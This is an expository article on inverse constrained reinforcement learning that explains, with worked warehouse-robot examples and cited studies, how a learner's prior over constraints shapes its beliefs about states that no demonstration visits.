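# How the prior over constraints determines beliefs about undemonstrated states

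## Learning what is forbidden from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers unknown prohibitions by watching someone who obeys them. If experienced drivers make a hundred trips across a warehouse and never cut a particular corner, although doing so would save time, a robot with a record of these trips can conclude that the corner is off limits. The approach is attractive where people follow rules they would struggle to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cars merging on a highway, where the gap a good driver keeps can't be specified as a fixed number of metres because it depends on speed, traffic and weather.

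Demonstrations cover only part of the world, though. The robot will eventually face a stretch of floor that no driver went near, and it needs some belief about whether it may go there. If the recorded trips have no bearing on that stretch, the belief has to come from the prior, meaning what the robot's designers assumed about prohibitions before any trip took place. Two robots with the same recordings and different priors can hold opposite beliefs about that floor, and a wrong belief leads to either an accident or a needless detour.

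### States, rewards and constraints

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. For a delivery robot, a state might be the floor cell it stands on, and an action might be a step to the left. A trajectory, written $\xi$, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a trip to its end, and a demonstration is a trajectory shown to the learner. The reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The total reward of a trajectory, $R(\xi)$, is the sum of these numbers, sometimes with smaller weights on later steps. The robot's reward might be minus the distance travelled, so that shorter trips score higher.

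A constraint is a set of states the demonstrator must not enter or actions it must not take, whatever the reward. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) represent a constraint as a set $C$ of state-action pairs. $C$ can contain every pair with a particular state, action, or feature, or it can be a union of such sets. A feature is a property that several states can share, such as floor type or speed.

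Their example is a car model general enough for almost any vehicle, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For one car on one road, a speed limit rules out states above 100 km/h, and a weak engine rules out accelerations above 4 m/s². The first limit is legal and the second physical, but no recording of this car will contain a violation of either, and the formalism treats them alike. A state is then forbidden simply if it is in $C$, and a learner's belief that a state is forbidden is a probability.

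The discussion so far concerns hard constraints, which allow no exceptions. The survey by Liu and colleagues also covers soft constraints, which assign a cost to each state-action pair and cap the expected total. A soft constraint permits visits to a high-cost state if they are rare enough to keep the expected total under the cap. Hard constraints make it simpler to reason about unvisited states, because each state is either forbidden or not, and the learner is only unsure which.

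### Why infer a constraint and not a penalty

Inverse reinforcement learning, from which ICRL descends, infers a reward function from behaviour. It could explain why the demonstrator avoids the corner by assigning the corner a large negative reward. On the original task, this explanation may be impossible to distinguish from a constraint, but the two imply different behaviour when the task changes.

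The survey shows this with a small routing problem. The shortest path runs through a state $s^c$ and earns a reward of 10, while the second-shortest avoids $s^c$ and earns 9. The demonstrator always takes the second path. One learner concludes that $s^c$ is forbidden. Another concludes that $s^c$ carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which explains the choice equally well because it reduces the short path's reward to 8.5. If the second path earns only 8 in a new setting, the first learner still avoids $s^c$, but the second goes through it because 8.5 is more than 8. Enough extra reward can outweigh a finite penalty, so the second learner may enter $s^c$ even if the demonstrator was obeying a prohibition that held regardless of reward.

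The main reason to infer constraints separately from the reward is that the learner can carry them to other tasks. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) reported that constraints learned from one agent transferred to agents with different bodies and different rewards. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen and colleagues, 2024) explored whether an ordinary inverse-reinforcement-learning algorithm could instead recover the reward and the penalty as one combined quantity for the robot to maximise. The survey accepts that this makes training more stable but argues that the combined quantity generalises less well, for the reason the routing problem shows. This objection seems right when the demonstrator was avoiding a cliff edge or a legal limit. If the demonstrator was instead trading off what they avoided against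 other goals, a penalty describes their behaviour more accurately, and a hard constraint will make the robot too inflexible.

To infer constraints in this way, the learner usually has to know the reward already. Someone who walks the long way round a corner may be obeying a rule or may just prefer that route. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that various combinations of reward and constraint can produce the same demonstrations, so ICRL algorithms generally treat the reward as observable and infer only the constraint. Scobee and Sastry write that the reward can be a generic objective, such as "minimise time to the goal", or can be learned from behaviour recorded before the constraint existed. They used the second method in an experiment where they learned a reward from people crossing an empty room, put an obstacle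 on the floor, and then inferred its position from the paths of 16 volunteers.

The assumption that the learner knows the reward is still standard. For example, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, work with observable rewards and unknown constraints. The assumption is fragile because a learner with the wrong reward will attribute whatever that reward fails to explain to a constraint. Gaurav and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, similarly hypothesise that their method, given suboptimal demonstrations, would learn alternative constraints under which the demonstrated behaviour becomes optimal.

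### The maximum-entropy demonstrator

To reason backwards from behaviour to constraints, the learner needs a model that runs forwards, from a constraint to the behaviour it would produce. Real demonstrators are not perfect optimisers, so the model has to leave room for second-best choices. Much of ICRL uses the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 for inferring rewards and which Scobee and Sastry adapted to constraints. Under this model a demonstrator who respects the constraint set $C$ follows trajectory $\xi$ with probability

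$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ if } C \text{ allows } \xi, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where

$$Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi')}.$$

Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^R$ over every trajectory that $C$ allows, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. A scale factor on the reward, here absorbed into $R$, controls how careful the demonstrator is. At very large values the demonstrator always picks the best trajectory, and at zero picks at random.

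Suppose a demonstrator chooses among three routes with rewards 2, 1 and 0. With no constraint, $Z = e^2 + e + 1 \approx 11.1$, and the demonstrator takes the routes with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If a constraint blocks the best route, $Z$ drops to about 3.7, and the probabilities of the other two rise to about 73% and 27%. A learner who keeps seeing the middle route therefore has reason to suspect that something blocks the best one.

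Removing the constraint in question from the model gives the unconstrained demonstrator, which is the same person behaving as if that constraint did not exist. Every inference from avoidance compares the demonstrations with this predicted behavior. A region that the demonstrations never enter is informative only to the extent that an unconstrained demonstrator would have entered it.

For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

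$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)},$$

provided that $C$ allows all of them. If even one demonstration breaks $C$, the probability is zero. This quantity, the probability of the demonstrations if $C$ were the true constraint set, is the likelihood of $C$. The product on the right does not depend on $C$ at all, since the reward is known and the demonstrations are already in hand. Only $Z(C)$ varies. So among the constraint sets that no demonstration breaks, the likelihood favours those that rule out the most $e^R$, which means those that rule out what an unconstrained demonstrator would most probably have done.

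The formula is exact only in a deterministic world, where each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, a demonstrator's path depends partly on luck, and later work uses a version of the model that conditions each choice on what the demonstrator knew at the time. Another weakness is that the model doesn't allow for any violations, so if one careless driver among the hundred crossed the corner, it would rule out the possibility that the corner is forbidden.

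### From likelihood to belief

Likelihood alone is not yet a belief. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior $P(C)$, the probability that the learner gives to each constraint set before seeing any demonstration:

$$P(C \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid C)\,P(C)}{\sum_{C'} P(\mathcal{D} \mid C')\,P(C')}.$$

The result is the posterior, the probability of each constraint set given the demonstrations. The learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the constraint sets that contain a state to get the probability that the state is forbidden.

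Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior, so the posterior ranks candidate sets by likelihood alone, and they look only for the single best set $C^*$. They point out that if every possible set is a candidate, the best one always forbids everything the demonstrator was not seen doing, because each additional prohibition can only shrink $Z(C)$. They call this solution trivial and avoid it by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping when the fit barely improves. The stopping rule is a further assumption about what constraints are like, and it does not come from the demonstrations.

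Keeping only the most probable constraint set also discards information about how probable the alternatives were. Suppose two candidate sets are consistent with the demonstrations. One forbids the warehouse corner and has posterior probability 0.55. The other forbids both the corner and the aisle beside it and has probability 0.45. A robot that uses only the first set will treat the aisle as safe, even though the full posterior gives it a 45% chance of being forbidden, a risk few people would accept when routing a forklift.

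In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) argued for keeping the whole posterior, partly because a learner can use it to plan cautiously and to choose which further demonstrations to request. The survey describes their method's starting prior as uninformative. Liu and colleagues, in their benchmark paper, extended the idea to continuous states with a neural network that outputs, for each state and action, a distribution over how permissible that action is.

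In practice, methods often reduce the posterior to a single estimate. Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that the posterior has no closed form, so earlier work fits a simpler distribution to it and returns the mean. Their method instead lets the user choose a confidence level and returns a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one with that level of confidence. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses the posterior to seek demonstrations that would reduce the remaining uncertainty, and tests this approach on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm.

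Other recent work tries to generate the missing examples of violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations to learn how the robot moves, then generates nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated ones. Since the expert passed up that reward, the learner treats these trajectories as examples of violations. This way, a real robot doesn't have to break the constraints for the learner to discover them. But the method works only near the demonstrations and only where there is extra reward to pass up, which much of the environment doesn't offer.

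### An example floor

In a hypothetical example, a learner who knows the demonstrator's reward watches 20 trips across a floor of square cells. All the cells on the demonstrated routes have ordinary flooring. Cell A has red flooring, and an unconstrained demonstrator would cross it in 40% of trips. None of the 20 demonstrations enters it. If A were permitted and the trips were independent, the probability of this would be $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000.

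Four more cells appear in no demonstration. Unlike A, they lie where even an unconstrained demonstrator would almost never go.

| Cell | Position | Flooring | How often an unconstrained demonstrator enters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | across a common route | red | 40% of trips |
| B | next to A | ordinary | almost never |
| C | far from A | red | almost never |
| D | far from A | ordinary | almost never |
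| E | far from A | a surface found nowhere else | almost never |

In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues say it is reasonable to infer that a place the experts never visited "must be unsafe". Their simulated robot tasks give some support for this inference, because the reward increases with distance covered and an unconstrained robot would probably have entered the blocked region. The same reasoning applies to cell A, but not obviously to the other four cells, which the demonstrator had almost no reason to enter whether or not they were forbidden.

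The robot may still get an errand of its own that crosses B, C, D or E. What should the learner believe about them?

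## When demonstrations carry no evidence about a state

Cell A differs from cells B to E in the result of one calculation. The learner takes two hypotheses that differ only on whether a particular state is forbidden, and calculates how much more probable the demonstrations are under one than under the other.

### How avoidance becomes evidence

Take a state $s$ that no demonstration enters, and let $C$ stand for all the other constraints, which the learner knows for now. Let $p$ be the probability that a demonstrator who obeys $C$, but is free to enter $s$, passes through $s$ at least once during a trip. Under the maximum-entropy model, $p$ is the share of $Z(C)$ that comes from trajectories through $s$. Forbidding $s$ removes those trajectories and no others, so the sum shrinks to

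$$Z(C + s) = (1-p)\,Z(C),$$

where $C + s$ means $C$ with $s$ added. Since the two likelihoods differ only in the factor $1/Z^N$, their ratio is

$$\frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid C + s)}{P(\mathcal{D} \mid C)} = \frac{1}{(1-p)^N}.$$

If a demonstrator can't enter $s$, the same total probability is spread over fewer routes, so each remaining route becomes $1/(1-p)$ times as probable, where $p$ is the probability of passing through $s$ when it is open. In the earlier example with three routes, blocking the best one ($p \approx 0.67$) tripled the probability of each of the other two. A learner who watches $N$ trips that all avoid $s$ multiplies the odds that $s$ is blocked by this factor $N$ times.

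Statisticians call such a ratio a Bayes factor. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) describes it as the change in the prior odds after observing the data. The learner multiplies its prior odds that a cell is forbidden by the Bayes factor to get its posterior odds. For cell A, the factor is about 27,000, so a learner that began with a 10% belief that A is forbidden (odds of 1 to 9) ends with odds of about 3,000 to 1.

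The table applies the formula to three states, each with a 10% starting belief. The last column gives the number of trips needed for a Bayes factor of 20.

| Chance $p$ that an unconstrained demonstrator enters | Trips $N$ | Bayes factor | Belief that the state is forbidden | Trips needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | about 27,000 | 99.97% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 9.3 | 51% | 14 |
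| 0.001 | 10 | 1.01 | 10.1% | about 3,000 |

On a scale that Kass and Raftery proposed in 1995 and Sosa and colleagues reproduce, a Bayes factor below 3 is hardly worth mentioning, one between 3 and 20 is "positive" evidence, and "strong" evidence begins at 20. When $p$ is small, the Bayes factor is close to $e^{Np}$, where $Np$ is the expected number of trips in the record on which an unconstrained demonstrator would have entered the state. One expected entry gives a factor of about 2.7, so as a rule of thumb, avoidance starts to count as evidence once the record is long enough that the learner should have expected to see the state at least once.

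The starting belief has little effect on the final belief in the top row but fully determines it in the bottom row. Suppose one learner starts with a 0.1% belief that a state is forbidden and another starts with 50%. If the state is cell A, 20 trips raise their beliefs to 96.5% and over 99.99%, so both learners will stay away from it. If it is the state in the bottom row, ten trips leave their beliefs unchanged at 0.1% and 50%.

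While the other constraints stay fixed, the absence of visits to $s$ can only raise the belief that $s$ is forbidden or leave it unchanged, because $1/(1-p)^N$ is never less than 1. Only a visit can lower it, and in this model a single visit brings it to zero.

The same arithmetic applies when actions have random outcomes. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, showed that adding a constraint still rescales the probability of every permitted demonstration by one number, the ratio of the normalising constants with and without the constraint. That ratio replaces $1-p$, so demonstrations provide little evidence for a constraint that barely changes the normalising constant.

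### Where the evidence runs out

An undemonstrated state is one that appears in no demonstration. It is also a no-evidence state if forbidding it would hardly change the probability of the demonstrations. Cell A is undemonstrated, but there is plenty of evidence against it. Cells B to E are no-evidence states because $p$ is close to zero for each. $p$ can become this small in several ways.

Demonstrations most often carry no evidence about a state or action because it is useless for the task. Scobee and Sastry found an example in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where an agent could move in eight directions and had to take a short path from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner. The true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and left. From 100 demonstrations, their algorithm recovered constraints on a feature, an action and some states, all of them correct, but it never found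 this ban. The goal lay to the right, so an agent without the ban would almost never have made that move either. The demonstrations are practically the same with or without the ban, so the algorithm's failure to find it was not a flaw in the likelihood calculation.

But an algorithm that outputs a list of constraints doesn't mark this difference. The list omits both the up-left move and a move that the demonstrator made a hundred times. Someone who reads it as a complete set of rules will treat both moves as permitted, although the demonstrations support this only for the second.

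McPherson and colleagues got a similar result for states. Their simulated world also had eight directions of movement, with a 10% chance that a move would slip in a random other direction, and they too used 100 demonstrations. The first three constraints their algorithm added raised the likelihood drastically, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth was a true constraint, but the sixth was a false one on the boundary of the demonstrated area, even though there were true constraints still to be found outside it. This error makes sense for a method that, like Scobee and Sastry's, adds constraints one at a time, starting with those that rule out the most probability. A slightly careless agent might still have wandered into the cells just outside the travelled area, so $p$ is small for these cells and even smaller for cells further out. Once the method has added the constraints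 that the demonstrations support, it therefore favours cells close to the demonstrated paths.

Other constraints can also prevent demonstrations from carrying evidence about a state. The value of $p$ depends on $C$, the rest of the rules, because it describes a demonstrator who obeys them. Suppose the warehouse has a storeroom with one doorway, and the learner already knows that the doorway is forbidden. A driver who obeys the rules cannot reach the storeroom, so $p = 0$ and the Bayes factor is exactly 1, however many trips the record contains and however attractive the storeroom would be to a driver who could get in.

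The situation is less obvious if the learner doesn't know whether the doorway is forbidden. Suppose the storeroom has an exit on its far side, so the doorway and storeroom form a shortcut that an unconstrained driver would take on 40% of trips. Nobody takes it in 20 trips. The doorway, the storeroom, or both might be forbidden, and the demonstrations are equally probable in all three cases because each blocks the same routes. If the learner initially gave each place an independent 10% chance of being forbidden, its beliefs change as follows.

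| Hypothesis | Before the trips | After 20 trips | In the limit of endless trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is forbidden | 81% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Only the doorway | 9% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Only the storeroom | 9% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Both | 1% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The trips almost eliminate the possibility that the shortcut is open. But they give no evidence about which place is forbidden, or whether both are, so the last three rows keep their prior ratio of 9 to 9 to 1. The learner ends up 53% sure that the storeroom is forbidden. If it had started with 50% for each place instead of 10%, it would have ended up 67% sure, and more trips would not make the two figures converge.

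Scobee and Sastry's experiment with human volunteers had a milder version of this problem, because their algorithm did not mark every cell the obstacle covered. The cells it did mark already made visits to the others unlikely, so marking the others too would have done little more to explain the demonstrations. A looser stopping threshold might have added them, but it also risked adding more false constraints to the three already in the result.

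### What the data never revise

The storeroom example is an instance of a general result about what statisticians call non-identified quantities. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) gives the standard definitions. Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if they give every possible dataset the same probability, and a quantity is identified if it is the same for any two observationally equivalent values. Whether the shortcut is closed is identified, but whether the storeroom is forbidden is not, because it is forbidden under some of the equivalent hypotheses and allowed under others.

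San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, give a very small example with three hypotheses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and an observation with two possible outcomes. The first outcome has probability 1/2 under $a_1$ and 1/3 under both $a_2$ and $a_3$. Suppose the prior probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%. If the first outcome occurs, Bayes' rule changes them to 60%, 32% and 8%. The combined probability of $a_2$ and $a_3$ has dropped from 50% to 40%, but $a_2$ is still four times as probable as $a_3$. This ratio stays the same after any outcome and any number of repetitions, because the likelihoods of $a_2$ and $a_3$ are always equal and cancel.

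For the general case, it helps to split what the learner is unsure about into two parts. Let "seen" be the part on which the probability of the demonstrations depends, such as whether cell A is forbidden or whether the shortcut is closed. Let "unseen" be everything else about the constraint, including the status of any no-evidence state. The label "seen" is a little loose, since nobody entered cell A, but trips that should have entered it and didn't are informative about it. Once the seen part is fixed, the unseen part makes no difference to the demonstrations:

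$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{seen}, \text{unseen}) = p(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{seen}).$$

This is a statement of conditional independence, the concept that Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, used as a common framework for large parts of statistics, the identification of parameters among them. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(\text{unseen} \mid \text{seen}, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{seen}, \text{unseen})\; p(\text{unseen} \mid \text{seen})}{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{seen})} = p(\text{unseen} \mid \text{seen}).$$

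The two likelihood terms cancel, leaving the conditional prior unchanged. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, likewise states that for any dataset, the conditional distribution of the non-identified part given the identified part is the same after the data as before.

The learner doesn't know the seen part for certain, so the last step is to average over what it still considers possible:

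$$p(\text{unseen} \mid \mathcal{D}) = \int p(\text{unseen} \mid \text{seen})\; p(\text{seen} \mid \mathcal{D})\; d\,\text{seen}.$$

When there are finitely many possibilities, as on a floor of cells, the integral is a sum. Only the second factor depends on the demonstrations. The first factor is a rule for inferring what the learner has no evidence about from what it has evidence about, and the designers fixed this rule when they chose the prior.

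The equality is exact for the storeroom behind a doorway and a close approximation for cells B to E, where $p$ is tiny but not zero.

### How beliefs about unseen states can still move

*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) states that a Bayesian analysis of a non-identified model is always possible with a proper prior, but that some quantities will have identical marginal priors and posteriors. This doesn't mean that every quantity without direct evidence will, although people often shorten the result to "where there is no evidence, the posterior equals the prior".

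*Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) gives a medical example in which data can leave a prior unchanged. Each patient has one outcome with the treatment and another without it, and nobody can observe both in the same person. The data therefore contain no direct information about the correlation between the two outcomes. Unless the rest of the model restricts this correlation, its posterior is the same as its prior.

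On the warehouse floor, demonstrations carry no evidence about a cell like C if the learner has an independent prior, meaning that discovering one state is forbidden doesn't change the probability that any other state is. Then $p(\text{unseen} \mid \text{seen}) = p(\text{unseen})$, so nothing the learner finds out about A can change its belief about C. With any other prior, information about A can change that belief.

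Three learners each initially assign a 10% probability to A being forbidden and a 10% probability to C being forbidden. They all watch the same 20 trips.

- The first has an independent prior.
- The second thinks that the two cells tend to go together, perhaps because both have red flooring. If A is forbidden, it gives C a 60% chance of being forbidden as well, and if A is permitted, about 4%.
- The third is certain that exactly one of ten cells is forbidden, and A and C are both among the ten. The other eight are also places where nobody would go.

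After the trips, all three learners assign more than 99.9% probability to A being forbidden. For cell C, the first learner stays at 10%, the second rises to 60%, and the third falls below 0.01% because its prior allows only one forbidden cell, which is almost certainly A. Before the trips, the three learners had the same probability of being forbidden for each individual cell. Their beliefs about C, which no driver had any reason to visit, now differ only because their priors linked the cells differently.

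The third learner also shows that the earlier asymmetry applies only when the other constraints stay fixed. Avoidance of C can't be evidence that C is unconstrained, but avoidance of A can be, if under the prior a constraint on A makes a constraint on C less likely.

Gustafson calls this kind of change indirect learning. Florens and Simoni, like Poirier, distinguish data that are conditionally uninformative about a quantity from data that are marginally uninformative about it. The trips are conditionally uninformative about C because they add no information about it once you know the status of A. They are still marginally informative for the second and third learners, because those learners were uncertain about A and their priors linked C to it.

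Researchers disagree about whether this counts as learning. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) uses a permissive definition, under which Bayesian learning occurs whenever the posterior can differ from the prior. San Martín and González object that in such cases the data update only the identified part. They give the example of a researcher who wants to know how common a disease is and how accurate a diagnostic test for it is, but has no gold standard to check the test against. The test results can identify only the share of people who test positive. If this share is 20%, the disease might affect 20% of people and the test might be perfect, or the disease might affect 12.5% and the test might be right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A Bayesian program will still print a posterior for the disease rate, and San Martín and González think it should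 warn users that this posterior contains no new information about the disease rate itself.

The dispute is partly about words, since both sides accept the formula, but the warning seems justified for constraint learning. The second learner's output might list cell A at 99.97% and cell C at 60% in the same format. Twenty trips support the first number. The second depends on those trips and on an unchecked assumption about red floors, and if the assumption is wrong, nothing in the demonstrations will reveal it. In their three-hypothesis example, San Martín and González would go further and stop computing separate probabilities for $a_2$ and $a_3$. A scientist reporting results could reasonably do this, but a robot with a delivery on the far side of C can't, because it has to either cross the cell or go around.

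### Why more demonstrations of the same kind don't help

In most statistical problems, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. For identified quantities the same happens here. After 20 trips the learner is nearly certain about A, and after 2,000 it is certain for all practical purposes. In the averaging formula, $p(\text{seen} \mid \mathcal{D})$ closes in on the truth about the seen part, so the belief about the unseen part approaches

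$$p(\text{unseen} \mid \text{seen} = \text{truth}).$$

The prior determines this limit. For the second learner above, the belief that C is forbidden is 59.98% after 20 trips and approaches 60% with more trips. The extra trips affect this belief only by removing the remaining doubt about A.

Gustafson illustrates the limit with a study of HIV prevalence that tested 787 blood samples, of which 699 were negative, 52 were positive and 36 had missing results. If the analyst allows that people with missing results may differ from the rest, the recorded results give no information about what share of the missing results would have been positive. A prior that treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely therefore stays the same whatever the data. If the study had continued forever with the same proportions, the analyst would know that prevalence lies between 6.6% (all the missing results negative)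 and 11.2% (all positive), and would have a flat distribution over that range, centred on 8.9%. An analyst who instead assumed that results go missing at random would conclude from the same infinite data that prevalence is exactly 6.9%.

Only about 5% of that study's results are missing, which keeps the disagreement small. A robot, however, may have demonstrations for only a small part of a large building. The demonstrations also don't narrow the possibilities for any single cell they leave out, because "permitted" and "forbidden" are both fully compatible with them.

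Even a state with a small positive $p$, such as the one in the bottom row of the first table, would acquire strong evidence after enough trips, since $1/(1-p)^N$ grows without limit for any $p$ above zero. But such a small $p$ depends on assumptions that the learner can hardly test. Suppose the only route through C scores 14 units of reward below the best route. Under the maximum-entropy model, an unconstrained demonstrator takes it about once in 1.2 million trips, so 5,000 trips without a visit give a Bayes factor of 1.004. If the demonstrator is half as careful as the learner thinks, the effective gap halves to 7 units, the demonstrator takes the route about once in 1,100 trips, and the same record gives a Bayes factor of about 95. The learner can estimate from frequent trips how often the demonstrator settles for slightly worse routes. But to infer from this how often it would take absurd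 ones, the learner has to trust the exponential formula far outside the range where anyone has compared it with behaviour.

Demonstrations of a different kind can help because they change $p$, whereas repeating the original errands with the same drivers does not. If drivers start delivering to a shelf just beyond C, an unconstrained driver would cross C often, so a few trips would be enough to shift the belief about C substantially in either direction.

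Econometricians have developed ways to separate what the data contribute to a belief from what the prior contributes. A model is partially identified if the data narrow a quantity to a set of values without singling one out, as in the HIV study. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derived the large-sample form of the posterior in such models and used it to analyse how Bayesian and frequentist ranges for the unknown quantity differ. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proposes placing a prior only on the part that the data can identify, then reporting a posterior for the whole set of values consistent with that part, so that no prior on the non-identified part is needed.

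In the warehouse, this approach would give a confident answer for cell A, while for cell C it would give a set containing both "permitted" and "forbidden". This set accurately describes what the 20 trips establish, but it doesn't help a robot decide whether to go through C or around it. To decide, the robot needs a further assumption about which places tend to be forbidden.

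## Priors that treat constraints as rare

The simplest assumption of this kind is that few places are forbidden. A warehouse has thousands of cells that a robot may enter and a handful that it may not, so a cell with no evidence about it is probably safe to cross. Most constraint-learning methods use some version of this assumption, often as a stopping rule or a penalty rather than an explicit prior. Liu and colleagues include it in their survey's definition of the field's aim, which is to infer the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behaviour.

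### What goes wrong with a uniform prior

A designer with no opinion about constraints might give every constraint set the same prior probability, as Scobee and Sastry do initially. On a floor of 100 cells, this means $2^{100}$ equally probable sets. This prior gives a bad answer whether the learner keeps the single best set or the whole posterior, though the answer differs between the two cases.

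The single best set forbids every undemonstrated state, because a uniform prior does not offset the Bayes factor of $1/(1-p)^N$ in favour of each further prohibition. After one trip, the best set forbids the entire floor except for the cells on that trip's path. Each time a driver takes a new route, even a slightly different one, the driver violates the set and the learner has to withdraw some of its prohibitions. This is overfitting, since the set fits the recorded trips as well as any set could but predicts the next trip badly.

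The full posterior is milder but still hard to believe. Each cell is in exactly half of the $2^{100}$ sets, so a uniform prior over sets amounts to tossing a fair coin for each cell. Cells B to E each keep a 50% chance of being forbidden, and the learner expects half of all the cells without evidence to be forbidden. The uniform prior was meant to be neutral, but before the first trip it gives a probability of only about 1 in 65 quadrillion that ten or fewer of the 100 cells are forbidden.

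A floor like this, with half its cells closed at random, would usually have no way across. On a large square grid with moves in four directions, percolation theory shows that randomly open cells almost never form a path from one side to the other unless more than about 59% of them are open. A record of drivers routinely crossing the floor is therefore evidence against the uniform prior.

### An explicit rate

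The obvious repair is to weight the coin. Let each state be forbidden with probability $\rho$, independently of the others. On a floor of $n$ cells, a constraint set with $|C|$ forbidden cells then has prior probability

$$P(C) = \rho^{|C|}(1-\rho)^{n-|C|}.$$

Each additional forbidden cell multiplies this by $\rho/(1-\rho)$, which is 1/19 when $\rho = 0.05$. A cell now has to earn its place in the set. With the other constraints held fixed, the most probable set includes state $s$ only if the gain in likelihood outweighs the loss in prior probability:

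$$-N\log(1-p) > \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

When $\rho = 0.5$, the right-hand side is zero, so the rule again forbids every cell with positive $p$. The table shows how often an unconstrained demonstrator would have to pass through a cell for that cell's absence from the demonstrations to put it in the most probable set.

| Prior rate $\rho$ | $p$ needed with 10 trips | with 100 trips | with 1,000 trips |
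|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | anything above 0 | anything above 0 | anything above 0 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 0.05 | 25.5% | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| 0.01 | 36.8% | 4.5% | 0.46% |

If a cell is permitted, all $N$ drivers miss it by chance with probability $(1-p)^N$. The learner classifies the cell as forbidden once this probability falls below $\rho/(1-\rho)$, which is 1 in 19 for $\rho = 0.05$.

On the example floor, this learner becomes 99.93% sure that cell A is forbidden and leaves B to E at 5%. Once the trips have shown that the shortcut is closed, the learner gives a 48.7% probability that only the doorway is forbidden, 48.7% that only the storeroom behind it is, and 2.6% that both are, because one forbidden place is enough to explain why nobody came through. If the learner later discovers that the doorway is forbidden, its belief that the storeroom is forbidden drops back to 5%.

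### The case for assuming permission

The argument for a low $\rho$ starts from base rates. People design buildings, roads and software so that most of what they might want to do is allowed, and they use rules to mark the exceptions. A demonstrator who gets a job done by ordinary means is working in such an environment, so the learner should expect most undemonstrated states to be allowed too.

A prior that treats constraints as rare also reduces false positives when the learner judges many cells at once. Suppose a floor has 1,000 permitted cells, and drivers cross each one on 10% of trips. After 20 trips, about 122 cells will still be unvisited by chance. Under a uniform prior, the most probable constraint set forbids all 122. With $\rho = 0.05$, the threshold after 20 trips is a crossing rate of 13.7%, which is above the cells' 10% rate, so the most probable set includes none of them. Without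 some penalty for each prohibition, a learner that examines enough cells will always find many that appear forbidden.

False prohibitions are also unusually persistent. A robot that wrongly believes a corridor is closed will stay out and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake, whereas it will discover a constraint it has missed by violating it. This favours low $\rho$ only where the first violation does little harm, as when a robot scrapes a floor, and not where it could drive a forklift off a loading dock.

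Under such a prior, each no-evidence cell is probably permitted, but a long route through many of them may not be. At $\rho = 0.05$, a route through ten no-evidence cells has a 40% chance of crossing at least one forbidden cell. A learner that keeps the posterior can account for this risk, but one that keeps only the most probable constraint set treats the route as completely safe, because that set contains none of the ten cells.

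### A stopping rule that acts as a prior

Scobee and Sastry defined a minimal constraint as a ban on a single state, action or feature, and considered penalising a constraint set by the number of minimal constraints in it. On a log scale, a fixed penalty of $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$ per ban is the same as the independent prior above. They decided against the penalty because the number of possible constraint sets grows exponentially with the number of possible bans, and built up the set greedily instead.

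Their algorithm starts with only the constraints in the original model. It lists every minimal constraint that no demonstration breaks and calculates the share of trips on which the modelled demonstrator would break each one. It adds the constraint with the largest share, recalculates how the demonstrator would behave under it, and repeats. This greedy selection can miss the best combination, but two greedy choices rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair would, and the guarantee is at least 63% for any number of choices.

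The algorithm stops adding bans when the next one would reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by no more than a chosen amount $d$. This divergence measures how far the model's predicted distribution of trips is from the recorded one.

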